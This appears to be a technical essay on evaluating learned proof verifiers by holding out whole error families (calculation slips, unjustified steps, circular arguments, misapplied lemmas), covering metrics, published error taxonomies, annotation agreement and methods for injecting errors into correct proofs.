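# Leave-one-error-family-out evaluation of learned reasoning and proof verifiers

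## What holding out a kind of error tests

Leave-one-error-family-out evaluation tests models that judge whether reasoning is valid. An evaluator first sorts flawed proofs into error families by the reason they fail, such as arithmetic slips or lemmas applied where their conditions do not hold. The evaluator then trains a model on every family but one and measures how often it rejects proofs from the family left out. A high rate suggests that the model has learned something about valid reasoning in general rather than how to spot particular mistakes. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published the complete test for a model that judges proofs, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that held out something other than a kind of error.

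One example is a short proof of the claim that if *n* is a whole number and 12 divides *n*², then 144 divides *n*².

1. Since *n*² = *n* × *n*, 12 divides the product *n* × *n*.
2. By Euclid's lemma, a prime that divides a product of two whole numbers divides at least one of them. So 12 divides *n*.
3. Write *n* = 12*k*. Then *n*² = 144*k*², so 144 divides *n*².

The claim is false. When *n* = 6, *n*² is 36, which is divisible by 12 but not by 144. Every calculation in the proof is correct, but step 2 wrongly applies Euclid's lemma to 12, which is not prime.

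A model's training might include thousands of flawed proofs, all with arithmetic errors such as writing 12 × 12 as 124 or losing a minus sign. If the model learned to check whether each line follows from the lines above, it should reject this proof, which treats 12 as a prime without justification. But if it learned only to recheck arithmetic, it will find nothing wrong.

Checking only the conclusion can't establish that the argument is valid either. If 6 replaces 12 and 36 replaces 144, the claim becomes true, but step 2 is still just as bad. Language models often reach a right result through a wrong argument. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians look for the earliest error in 3,400 model-written solutions. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% of those to olympiad-level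 problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

### What a learned verifier is

A verifier is a model trained or prompted to judge whether reasoning is valid, and a learned verifier is one trained to do so. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a sequence of steps. It returns yes if the last step is a valid inference from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct, and no otherwise. To judge a whole proof, one runs the function on the first step, then on the first two steps, and so on. The verifier accepts the proof if every answer is yes; otherwise, the first no marks the error.

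That is a step-level verifier, whereas a whole-proof verifier returns a single verdict and need not locate the error. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two corresponding guarantees. Under "stepwise" soundness, the verifier rejects a proof at its first incorrect step, while under the weaker "overall" soundness, it only has to reject incorrect proofs. The difference matters when testing kinds of error because a whole-proof verifier might reject the proof above on the grounds that the claim looks implausible, and be scored as correct without detecting the misuse of Euclid's lemma.

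Many step-level verifiers are process reward models (PRMs), which give each step a numerical score. A threshold turns the scores into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, treats the first step scoring below 0.5 as the error, and a solution with no such step as correct. A generative verifier instead writes an analysis before giving its verdict.

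A PRM learns to predict a label for each step of a solution. The most direct source of labels is people, as in PRM800K, a widely used dataset of human judgements on the steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. A cheaper method has a language model continue the solution many times from a given step and uses the share of continuations that reach the known answer as the label. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines this kind of score as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far, which is different from whether the step itself is correct. In the version of the proof with 6 and 36, a solver could continue from the bad step 2 to a true conclusion every time, so the step would get a high label. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), PRMs trained on estimated labels located errors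 markedly worse than one trained on PRM800K, despite having more data. A test of error families therefore needs the stricter definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context.

Developers use verifiers to choose the best of several finished solutions and to steer a search through partial ones. They also use the verdicts as a reward when training the model that writes the solutions.

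### Detection rate, false-rejection rate and balanced F1

Suppose a test set holds 50 flawed proofs and 150 valid ones, and a verifier rejects 20 of the flawed proofs and 15 of the valid ones. Its detection rate, the share of flawed proofs it rejects, is 20/50, or 40%. Its false-rejection rate, the share of valid proofs it rejects, is 15/150, or 10%. Its accuracy is 77.5%, only slightly above the 75% that a verifier would get by accepting every proof.

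Balanced F1 guards against this. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed proofs (here 0.40) and the accuracy on valid proofs (here 0.90):

2 × 0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 0.55

Accepting everything now scores zero and tossing a coin scores 0.50, so the verifier in the example is barely better than the coin. The correction matters because weak verifiers tend to accept everything. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 verifiers on 1,860 expert-graded steps from frontier models' solutions to competition problems. From the strongest prompted verifiers to the weakest, detection of incorrect steps fell towards zero while acceptance of correct ones rose towards 100%.

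Papers on verifiers differ on which class they call positive, so the same term can have different meanings. Most treat "valid" as positive, which makes the rate of detecting flawed proofs the "true negative rate" (TNR) and a wrongly accepted proof a "false positive". Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, instead treat "incorrect" as positive because they want to find errors, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does the same. Under this convention, a low "false positive rate" means few false alarms and does not measure missed errors.

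| Quantity | Name if "valid" is positive | Name if "flawed" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected (detection rate) | True negative rate | True positive rate |
| Flawed proofs accepted | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| Valid proofs rejected (false-rejection rate) | False negative rate | False positive rate |

Papers also differ in what they count as success on a flawed proof. Zheng and colleagues give credit only if the verifier identifies the first wrong step, so their accuracy on flawed solutions can be well below the rate at which the verifier detects that a solution is flawed. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 89.5 for judging whether whole solutions were correct and 69.7 for identifying the first wrong step.

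### Two hypotheses about what the verifier has learned

On the first account, which one can call the validity hypothesis, the verifier checks whether each step follows from what comes before it. Balcan and colleagues' theory assumes that the problem and the earlier steps are enough to judge the next step. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) define this kind of validity exactly for symbolic logic, calling a step "prefix-valid" if its conclusion can be derived, under a fixed set of rules, from the starting facts and the earlier steps. A wrong sum fails this condition, and so does "12 divides *n*". A verifier that had learned to check validity would need no examples of misapplied lemmas, though it would still need to know the lemma. The proof above states Euclid's lemma in full, whereas a proof that only named it would also test the verifier's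 memory.

The property may be less unified than this suggests. When Chi and Wang planted errors in correct chains of logic, they could confirm most of them by showing that the new conclusion could not be derived from the earlier steps. Structural errors, such as a rule used backwards or a circular chain of dependence, needed separate checks because the statements involved could still be compatible with the rule. A verifier might have learned to test derivability and still miss circular reasoning.

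The cue hypothesis holds that the verifier has learned a separate set of cues for each error family, perhaps digits that disagree or a sign that changes between two lines. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found similar behavior in small language models. The researchers gave four models, of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. Each test pair contained a flawed solution and a correct one. When the wrong number appeared in only the sum or only the final answer, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of the pairs correctly. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, it judged about 12% correctly, even though all four models could work out every sum. Inside the models, the researchers found components that compared the digits of the two numbers and largely determined the verdict. These models were small by current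 standards and not trained as verifiers, so the result cannot show how a large learned verifier works. It does show that comparing digits can look like checking arithmetic when the wrong number appears in only one place.

Evidence from trained reward models supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the problem statement and had reward models score the solution alone. The scores changed little. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the problem and 66.1% without it. The solver alone reached 64.4%. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models rely more on learned patterns than on understanding the problem. That may be right, but written solutions tend to repeat the problem's data, so a verifier that did check each step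 against the previous one could also do well without the problem statement.

Testing a verifier on new problems with familiar errors cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a similar problem with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the shapes change corners, because it learned location and ignored shape. New pictures with the old arrangement would not have exposed this, since both rules give the same answers on them. Similarly, a verifier trained on arithmetic slips will catch slips in new proofs whether it checks inferences or compares digits.

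If the validity hypothesis is right, training on the other families (the seen families) should also raise detection on the held-out family. If the cue hypothesis is right, detection there should stay about where it was in the base verifier, the same model before any verifier training. Real verifiers may well fall in between, because families can share some cues but not others. Shared cues can also come from the way the evaluator made the data. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that synthetic errors can carry superficial artefacts that a model may exploit. A verifier that had learned to recognise edited text would catch a new family of edited proofs even if it could not judge validity.

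### Four things a test can hold out

"Generalisation to unseen data" can mean at least four things for a verifier, depending on what the evaluator kept out of training.

Evaluators usually hold out problems, so the verifier is tested on new questions of the same sort, with the same sorts of mistake. They can also hold out a subject domain. Chi and Wang trained a PRM on symbolic logic alone and tested it on the mathematical solutions in *ProcessBench*, where its average F1 rose from 4.1 before training to 19.2 after 20,000 examples. The training carried over to some extent, though 19.2 is still a poor score. Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on traces of a model's internal computation and found that the signs of error in Boolean logic, arithmetic and word problems were highly specific to each domain.

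A third possibility is to hold out the model that wrote the solutions. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge solutions by all three, and Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for every judge to catch. The experiment did not train a verifier on some models' solutions and hold out others, but it shows why a verifier's score on one model's solutions may not predict its score on another's.

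The fourth option is to hold out the error family, which is awkward to do with common benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues listed some broad types of error as guidance but did not ask their annotators to record each error's type, because they thought sorting the errors was intractable. Anyone wanting to split their data by family would have to relabel it first.

The four also tend to change together. Moving from algebra to geometry changes the mix of errors as well as the subject, and a stronger writer probably makes fewer arithmetic slips and more subtle errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading open PRM, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in *ProcessBench* and 37.3 in *Hard2Verify*. *Hard2Verify* has harder, more open-ended problems and much stronger writers, so we can't tell how much of the drop, if any, came from unfamiliar kinds of error. To isolate the effect of the error family, the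 evaluator has to keep the other three as constant as possible.

The error family matters most when a prover, a model that writes proofs, trains against the verifier's verdicts, because training then rewards any flawed proof the verifier accepts. For example, 100 attempts at a hard problem might yield one valid proof, four that misapply a lemma and 95 with other flaws. A verifier that catches every flaw except misapplied lemmas detects 96% of the flawed proofs and rejects no valid ones, yet four of the five proofs it accepts are wrong. More attempts do not help, because Agrawal and colleagues prove that with continued sampling, the chance that an accepted proof is valid approaches *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*α*), where *p* is the share of attempts that are valid and *α* the share of flawed attempts that the verifier accepts. In this example, the chance is 20%. False rejections, by contrast, only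 slow the search down. If the verdict also serves as a training reward, the prover learns from the four bad proofs as well as the good one. Its later attempts can then contain more misapplied lemmas than the data used to evaluate the verifier, even if nobody set out to train an adversarial prover.

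## Choosing and defining the error families

To hold out misapplied lemmas, an evaluator first has to decide which flawed proofs misapply a lemma. Researchers have published several lists of error types for mathematical reasoning, mostly to describe how models fail. If a list is used to hold out families, two people reading the same proof should also usually choose the same category, because a misclassified proof can leave the held-out error in the training data.

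### How researchers built the published lists

Some researchers define error families by reading failed proofs and looking for patterns. For *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) recruited seven evaluators who had won national olympiad medals or who held or were pursuing relevant doctorates. They read models' solutions to olympiad problems and found six recurring fallacies: general claims based on a few examples, methods proposed without verification, invented facts, circular reasoning, solutions by trial and error, and serious calculation mistakes. They then labelled solutions to 455 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists, allowing more than one label per solution. A team lead reviewed the labels for consistency, and the team discussed borderline cases.

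Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, took the same approach with much less material. They started from First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research, and from those mathematicians' notes on what was wrong with the models' answers. They proposed four failure modes: fabricated citations, "smuggled" premises (claims that the argument depends on but does not support), silently altered problems, and local steps that the proof never shows are compatible. They also audited eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. One person seems to have done all the labelling, so there was no second set of labels to compare.

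Lists made this way closely reflect the mistakes models make, but they depend on which proofs people read. None of the six fallacies in *Brains vs. Bytes* covers applying a true theorem when its conditions don't hold. That may be because olympiad problems need only school mathematics and so offer few theorems to misapply.

Other researchers fix the list in advance. An early example is *NATURALPROVER* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which graded proofs by models based on GPT-3 using 16 error types in five groups: misused references, faulty equations, other reasoning errors, language errors and symbol errors. Fifteen mathematics students, from undergraduates to doctoral students, marked which types occurred in each step. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed somewhat better on the broad groups.

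For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students with competition experience sorted flawed solutions into five types: guesses, circular reasoning, inequality errors, calculation errors and other logical fallacies. Three annotators reviewed each label in turn.

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) defined nine categories, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite correct solutions so that they contained a given kind of flaw. Each label therefore comes from the instruction to GPT-4o. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the data and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, but this pass rate does not measure whether two people would independently choose the same category. The ninth category tests whether a verifier accepts different correct solutions to the same problem, so it contains no errors.

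A third approach is to have a model sort the errors. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defined ten failure modes plus "Others" and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign one or more to each failed proof. People checked 240 of the model's verdicts but recorded only whether each proof passed or failed, so the reported human-model agreement does not measure how well the model sorted errors.

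*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most detailed lists, with ten error types in four groups: strategy, assumption, reasoning and structural errors. Experts with doctoral-level training marked where each proof went wrong, but the paper does not report who sorted the errors into types or how often the sorters agreed. The 96.7% agreement it reports is for a different task, in which a model compares a verifier's analysis with the experts' notes.

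Error types can also be part of a verifier's design. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma et al., 2025) presents PathFinder-PRM, which checks each step for mathematical errors and consistency errors, then combines the two signals to estimate whether the step is correct. Its training set of about 400,000 samples was built by adding labels to PRM800K and to other model-written solutions. Two categories are too few for a held-out test. For example, a circular argument may contain no false mathematics and no contradiction, so it is unclear which category it belongs to. Error lists for science problems with diagrams add types such as misread figures and missing solutions.

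### Four working families

Grouping errors by what a verifier must do to catch them is more useful for this test. Calculation slips, unjustified steps, circular arguments and misapplied lemmas each require a different ability.

A calculation slip is an arithmetic or algebraic operation with a wrong result, where everything needed to redo the operation is on the page:

1. Let *n* = 2*k* + 1.
2. Then *n*² = 4*k*² + 2*k* + 1.

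The middle term should be 4*k*. The verifier can catch this error by recomputing that line alone.

An unjustified step makes a claim that the proof needs and that is not routine, without arguing for it or taking it from a known result:

1. Let *p* be a prime greater than 3.
2. Clearly, 24 divides *p*² − 1.

The claim is true, so recomputation won't expose a mistake. The missing argument is that 8 divides *p*² − 1 = (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1) because the factors are consecutive even numbers, and 3 divides one of the factors because it does not divide *p*. A research paper could omit this argument, but an exam answer probably could not. The verifier needs a standard for how much detail is enough, and the evaluator has to write it down.

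Kong and colleagues tell models writing proofs that they may use a named theorem without proving it if it is famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page. Without a shared standard for which theorems need proof, labels become unreliable. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Gemini sometimes marked a proof as incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when the proof applied it correctly.

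False claims stated without an argument also belong in this family, because a verifier can reject them for lack of support without detecting that they are false.

A circular argument relies on the claim it is meant to prove, or on something that in turn depends on that claim:

1. The angles of a triangle add up to 180°, because each exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles.
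2. Each exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, because the angles of a triangle add up to 180°.

Both statements are true in plane geometry, and each follows from the other. A verifier that checked one line while taking the other as known would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, a verifier has to track dependencies across the proof and detect the cycle.

A misapplied lemma is a real result used where one of its conditions fails:

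1. The function *f*(*x*) = |*x*| is continuous from −1 to 1, and *f*(−1) = *f*(1).
2. By Rolle's theorem, *f*′(*c*) = 0 for some *c* between −1 and 1.

Rolle's theorem also requires the function to have a derivative everywhere between the endpoints, and |*x*| has none at 0. No point *c* exists where the derivative is zero. The proof omits this condition, so detecting the error requires knowledge of the theorem's hypotheses.

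The table shows roughly where the published categories fall.

| Source | Calculation slips | Unjustified steps | Circular arguments | Misapplied lemmas | Outside the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welleck and colleagues | Invalid equation or derivation | Skipped steps | Self loop | Invalid use of a reference | Invented references, repetition, language and symbol errors |
| Song and colleagues | None specifically | Missing prerequisites | Some looping solutions | Results borrowed from the wrong domain | Redundancy, contradictions, false, overconfident or deceptive statements |
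| *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* | Some logic violations | Vague argument, overgeneralisation | Circular reasoning | Hidden assumption | Weaker claim proved, wrong cases, neglected boundaries, invalid construction, incomplete proof |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Calculation mistakes | Proof by example, unverified proposal, trial and error | Begging the question | None | Invented facts |
| *Right Is Not Enough* | Calculation errors, some inequality errors | Solution by guess | Circular reasoning | Some inequality errors | Other logical fallacies |
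| Kong and colleagues | Computational error | Logical leap, unjustified assumption, false fact | Circular reasoning | Theorem misapplication | Wrong aim, misread problem, incomplete argument, wrong internal reference |
| Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | None | Explicit premise smuggling | None | Implicit premise smuggling | Fabricated citations, altered problem, incompatible local steps |

Error categories with similar names can cover different errors. Song and colleagues treat circular logic as a kind of redundancy in which the reasoning returns to an earlier step. A solution that derives *x* = 3, does other work and then derives *x* = 3 again would count, although it may be valid. Their categories for overconfident and deceptive statements describe how an error is presented, so the same wrong formula could fall into either one depending on the wording.

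The inequality category in *Right Is Not Enough* is based on subject matter, so holding it out would remove a topic as well as a type of mistake.

### What the four families leave out

A proof can be sound at every step and still prove the wrong statement. Kong and colleagues give the example of a model that replaces the condition |*x*| > *M* with *x* > *M*, so its proof leaves out large negative values. To catch this error, a verifier has to compare the proof with the problem statement, and none of the four families directly tests that comparison.

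Incomplete case analysis is awkward to classify because the fault is an omission. Suppose a proof about all real numbers handles the positive and negative ones correctly but omits zero. Every line about a particular case is right, though the closing line, "so the claim holds for all real numbers", could be labeled unjustified. Incomplete case analysis makes more sense as a separate family, because a verifier catches it by listing the possible cases, which has little to do with how much detail a proof should give.

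Invented theorems also need separate treatment. They look like supported steps, and the verifier must detect that the cited result does not exist. In the solutions Mahdavi and colleagues studied, invented facts were the most frequent fallacy for four of the five models, so an evaluator with enough examples might reasonably make them a fifth family.

The four families therefore cover only some of the errors in failed proofs. Kong and colleagues classified 94 failed proofs from GPT-5.5 and 177 from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model. Under the mapping above, the four families account for 38 of GPT-5.5's failures (40%) and 98 of the smaller model's (55%). Most of GPT-5.5's remaining failures came from trying to prove the wrong thing or misreading the problem. A verifier could do well on all four families and still miss the errors that a strong prover makes most often.

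Some families are also rare in natural proofs. Theorem misapplication was the main label for two of GPT-5.5's failures and one of the smaller model's, though proofs with other main labels may contain it too. An evaluator who wants hundreds of examples will probably have to inject most of them.

### Sorting a proof that fits two families

Consider the functions *nx*ⁿ⁻¹ for *x* between 0 and 1. A proof claims that the area under them tends to 0 as *n* grows.

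1. For every *x* with 0 ≤ *x* < 1, *nx*ⁿ⁻¹ tends to 0.
2. The single point *x* = 1 contributes nothing to the area.
3. By a standard convergence theorem, the area tends to the area under the zero function, which is 0.

The area is actually 1 for every *n*. Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 looks like an unjustified step, since it names no theorem and checks no conditions. It also looks like a misapplied lemma, because the usual theorem here, dominated convergence, requires one function with finite area that is at least as large as every function in the sequence, and no such function exists.

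If *nx*ⁿ⁻¹ is replaced with *x*ⁿ and the wording of step 3 stays the same, the theorem applies because the constant function 1 is at least as large as every *x*ⁿ, and the conclusion is true. The only remaining objection is that the proof didn't check the condition, which is an unjustified step under a strict standard but not an error under a lenient one.

An evaluator can settle such cases by asking four questions about the faulty step, in order, and using the first that gets a yes:

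1. Does redoing an operation on quantities already on the page give a different result? If so, it is a calculation slip.
2. Is the missing support the claim itself, or something that depends on the claim? If so, it is a circular argument.
3. Does the step rely on a known result, named or not, whose conditions are false here? If so, it is a misapplied lemma.
4. Does the step need an argument or a check that the proof does not give? If so, it is an unjustified step.

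Unjustified steps come last because almost any faulty step also lacks a justification. Under these rules, the *nx*ⁿ⁻¹ proof misapplies a lemma and the *x*ⁿ proof at most skips a check. If the answer to all four questions is no, the proof belongs to none of the families.

Published definitions often combine unjustified steps and misapplied lemmas. Kong and colleagues define theorem misapplication to include both violating a theorem's conditions and failing to verify them. Premise smuggling is broader still. One model-written proof that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited presents a false claim about two probability measures as "a fundamental result". Another applies a real theorem to a modified integral that the theorem does not cover. Under the rules above, the first error is an unjustified step and the second is a misapplied lemma.

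The audit also suggests that detecting the two kinds of error takes different abilities. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and asks a model to judge each hit. It missed the errors in four of the eight proofs, all because the smuggled premise was implicit and there was no such phrase to find. Eight proofs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that searching for phrases is more useful for one kind of error than the other.

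Precise rules can't prevent every leak between families. If the evaluator holds out misapplied lemmas, the *x*ⁿ proof stays in the training set, labeled as an unjustified step. A verifier could learn to reject the phrase "by a standard convergence theorem" and then reject the *nx*ⁿ⁻¹ proof without checking any condition. To limit this, annotators can record a second label whenever a proof nearly fits another family. The evaluator then removes from training every proof with the held-out family as either label, and tests only on proofs where that family is the only label.

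### First errors and fatal errors

Many flawed proofs contain several mistakes, so a proof's error family also depends on which mistake is used to classify it. *ProcessBench* and similar benchmarks use the earliest one. This keeps annotation short and gives a clear target, since later steps may depend on the error. But Kong and colleagues argue that the earliest mistake in a model's proof is often a minor slip, while the flaw that invalidates the proof comes later.

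Annotators distinguish fatal errors, which invalidate the overall chain of reasoning, from recoverable errors, which are local and need only a small correction or an added justification. They record the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. If they can't decide whether an issue is fatal, recoverable or not an error, they flag it for discussion.

One of their examples is an attempted proof that, among closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions. Step 9 assumes that because the circle is the only candidate the calculation produces, it must be the shortest curve, without showing that a shortest curve exists. First-error labelling would put the mistake at step 5, and an annotator might file the proof under calculation slips, even though the fatal error is step 9, an unjustified step.

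For a held-out test, the fatal error is the better basis for assigning a proof to a family because it is the reason the proof fails. Other errors in the same proof can still distort the result. Suppose misapplied lemmas are the held-out family and a test proof also contains a minor sign error. A verifier trained on calculation slips might reject the proof only because of the sign error and still get credit for detecting the misapplied lemma. The evaluator can avoid this by testing on proofs with only one error.

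Training proofs have the reverse problem, because Kong and colleagues do not require annotators to record errors after the first fatal one. If the held-out family is misapplied lemmas, a proof classified under calculation slips because of step 3 might also misapply a lemma in step 7, and the verifier would train on the held-out error without anyone knowing. Someone has to check the later steps of each training proof for held-out errors, even if those steps no longer affect the proof's validity.

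It is cleaner to leave proofs with only recoverable errors out of the main test and report them separately. Kong and colleagues count these proofs as incorrect when scoring verifiers, but they also say that recoverable errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof. A verifier that accepts such a proof may therefore have judged the overall argument correctly.

This affects some families more than others. Many calculation slips are easy to repair, but a circular argument usually leaves the main claim without support. If the calculation family contains many harmless slips, a low detection rate might only mean that the verifier ignored them. Mahdavi and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only calculation mistakes serious enough to undermine the conclusion.

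### How broad a family should be

Holding out a narrow subtype is an easier test than holding out a broad family, because similar errors remain in the training data. Suppose an evaluator removes every misuse of Rolle's theorem but keeps proofs that apply Euclid's lemma to composite numbers. The verifier can still learn from those proofs to check whether a theorem's conditions are met. If it then catches misuses of Rolle's theorem, it has applied that check to a new theorem, but this doesn't show that it would check conditions if it had never seen a misapplied theorem.

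The breadth of the held-out family could greatly change the measured transfer. Suppose the base verifier rejects 40% of proofs that misuse Rolle's theorem. Training with only that subtype removed might raise the rate to 75%, while training with all misapplied lemmas removed might raise it to just 45%. The same training method would then appear to transfer strongly to an unseen error in the narrow test and hardly at all in the broad one.

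Published error groups are not always the right breadth for a held-out family. Kong and colleagues put theorem misapplication and unjustified assumptions in one group, and the two can be almost the same error. One proof might assume without justification that a space is finite-dimensional and then apply a theorem that requires it. Another might apply the same theorem without mentioning dimension. Holding out only theorem misapplication would leave the first proof in the training data.

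Their reasoning group has the opposite problem, since it contains logical leaps, circular reasoning, false facts and computational errors. Holding out the whole group would remove much of what the verifier needs to learn. If detection then fell sharply, the result wouldn't show which missing ability was responsible.

A two-level hierarchy lets the evaluator run both tests. The upper level consists of the four families, and the lower level divides each into a few subtypes, for example:

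| Family | Possible subtypes |
|---|---|
| Calculation slips | Wrong arithmetic; wrong algebraic expansion or simplification; lost sign |
| Unjustified steps | True claim with a missing argument; false claim with no argument; general claim based on examples |
| Circular arguments | Conclusion assumed outright; equivalent statement assumed; loop through several lemmas |
| Misapplied lemmas | Condition on a number or set fails; condition on a function fails; convergence condition fails |

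The evaluator trains the verifier once without one error subtype and once without the whole family, then scores both versions on the same test proofs. A large gap in detection means that the verifier relied on the other subtypes in that family. A small gap with high detection in both runs is better evidence that the verifier learned something that carries across families, if the labels are reliable.

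To find out whether they are, at least two people should label a sample of proofs without seeing each other's choices or a model's suggestion. In Kong and colleagues' project, annotators could see model-written assessments of each proof. They were told not to trust these by default, but the assessments could still lead two annotators to the same answer and make agreement look better than it is.

The evaluator should then report a statistic that corrects for chance. With two labellers, the usual choice is Cohen's kappa:

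κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of proofs on which the labellers agree and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each labeller puts 40% of proofs in one family, 30% in another, 20% in a third and 10% in the last. By chance they would agree on 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of proofs. If they agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.57. Fleiss' kappa, which Welleck and colleagues used, handles more than two labellers.

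The evaluator should report kappa for both levels of the hierarchy and for each family against all the others, along with the pairs of families that labellers confuse most often. A single overall kappa is not enough, because labellers might agree on nearly every calculation slip and still confuse misapplied lemmas with unjustified steps. If misapplied lemmas are held out and just 5% of 2,000 training proofs labelled as unjustified steps really misapply a lemma, the verifier trains on 100 examples of the held-out family. When labellers can't reliably separate two families, it is safer to merge them and hold them out together.

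## Producing flawed proofs for each family

The evaluator needs flawed proofs in each family. Some can contain injected errors, which someone deliberately puts into a correct proof, and others can contain natural errors, which people and models make while trying to write a correct one. Injected errors suit the main comparison between families, and natural errors show whether the result holds for the proofs that provers actually write.

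### What injected and natural errors can show

An evaluator who injects errors chooses the error family and the line where the proof goes wrong. The evaluator can use the same correct proofs for every family, which keeps the problems, the subject and the original writer constant. If training on three families then raises detection on the fourth, easier problems can't be the reason. Injection is also the practical way to get enough examples of rare families such as misapplied lemmas.

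A model may learn to catch injected errors without learning to catch natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, 2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained injected errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. The researchers later gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error and checked whether the next step admitted it. The natural errors came from versions of the models trained only on correct solutions.

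| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

For multiplication, 10,000 samples from the error injector included exact copies of at least 95% of each model's natural errors, so poor coverage doesn't explain the gap. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned to correct injected errors but not the context-dependent errors they tended to make themselves. A separate verifier might do better, since these models were judging mistakes much like their own. Even so, a verifier's high detection rate on injected errors is weak evidence that it will detect natural ones.

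Natural errors are harder to compare across families. Some families are rare, many proofs contain several mistakes, and different families may occur in different kinds of problems. If a verifier catches more natural calculation slips than misapplied lemmas, the reason could be the type of error, or that misapplied lemmas tend to occur in harder proofs.

### Injecting errors into symbolic logic

Chi and Wang automated injection for symbolic logic, where a program can check every step. Their method builds a correct chain backwards. It starts from the target conclusion, picks rule templates that could lead there, and does the same for each intermediate goal until it reaches the starting facts. A symbolic prover, which tests whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, confirms each step. A short chain of this type might be:

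1. A is true, and A implies B, so B is true.
2. Exactly one of B and C is true, so C is false.
3. Exactly one of C and D is true, so D is true.

The method then selects an intermediate step *k* and an error that fits the rule used there. If *k* is 2, the rule is "exactly one", so a suitable error is to read it as "both or neither", which makes C true.

Next, the prover tests whether "C is true" follows from the prefix, meaning the starting facts and the steps before *k*. If it did, the step would be valid after all and the method would discard the example. Here it doesn't follow, so the method keeps the error and recomputes the later steps as if C were true:

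1. A is true, and A implies B, so B is true.
2. Exactly one of B and C is true, so C is true.
3. Exactly one of C and D is true, so D is false.

Step 3 now follows from step 2. If it still concluded that D is true, it would contradict step 2, and a verifier could reject the chain just by noticing the inconsistency. Bertolazzi and colleagues put the same wrong number in two places and found that small models are prone to this kind of shortcut.

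The labels for the recomputed later steps depend on how validity is defined. Chi and Wang label the first wrong step and everything after it as invalid, because the later steps rest on a false one. Balcan and colleagues' definition assumes that the earlier steps are correct, so step 3 would be valid. Either convention can work for a step-level verifier, but the evaluator has to use the same one for every family.

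Finally, a language model turns both chains into prose. It writes a short background story about a fictional person, then writes two sentences for each symbol, one for "true" and one for "false". Both chains draw on the same set of sentences. In one published pair, the chains match until the last step, where the correct chain concludes that a character called London learned to navigate by sound before seeing the path, and the flawed chain concludes the opposite. The instructions also ban words that would reveal the label, such as "mistake", "invalid" and "unsupported".

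Testing whether the step follows from its prefix doesn't work for structural errors. In one of Chi and Wang's examples, about a baker called Monkey Buns, step 4 of the correct chain establishes that he makes animal-shaped pastries, and step 5 uses this to conclude that baking brings him joy. The flawed chain leaves out step 4 and goes straight to the conclusion. But a prover could derive the missing fact from the facts and rules it already has, so it would find that the conclusion follows, and the method would discard the example. Circular arguments cause a similar problem, because two statements that support each other may both be true and derivable in some other way.

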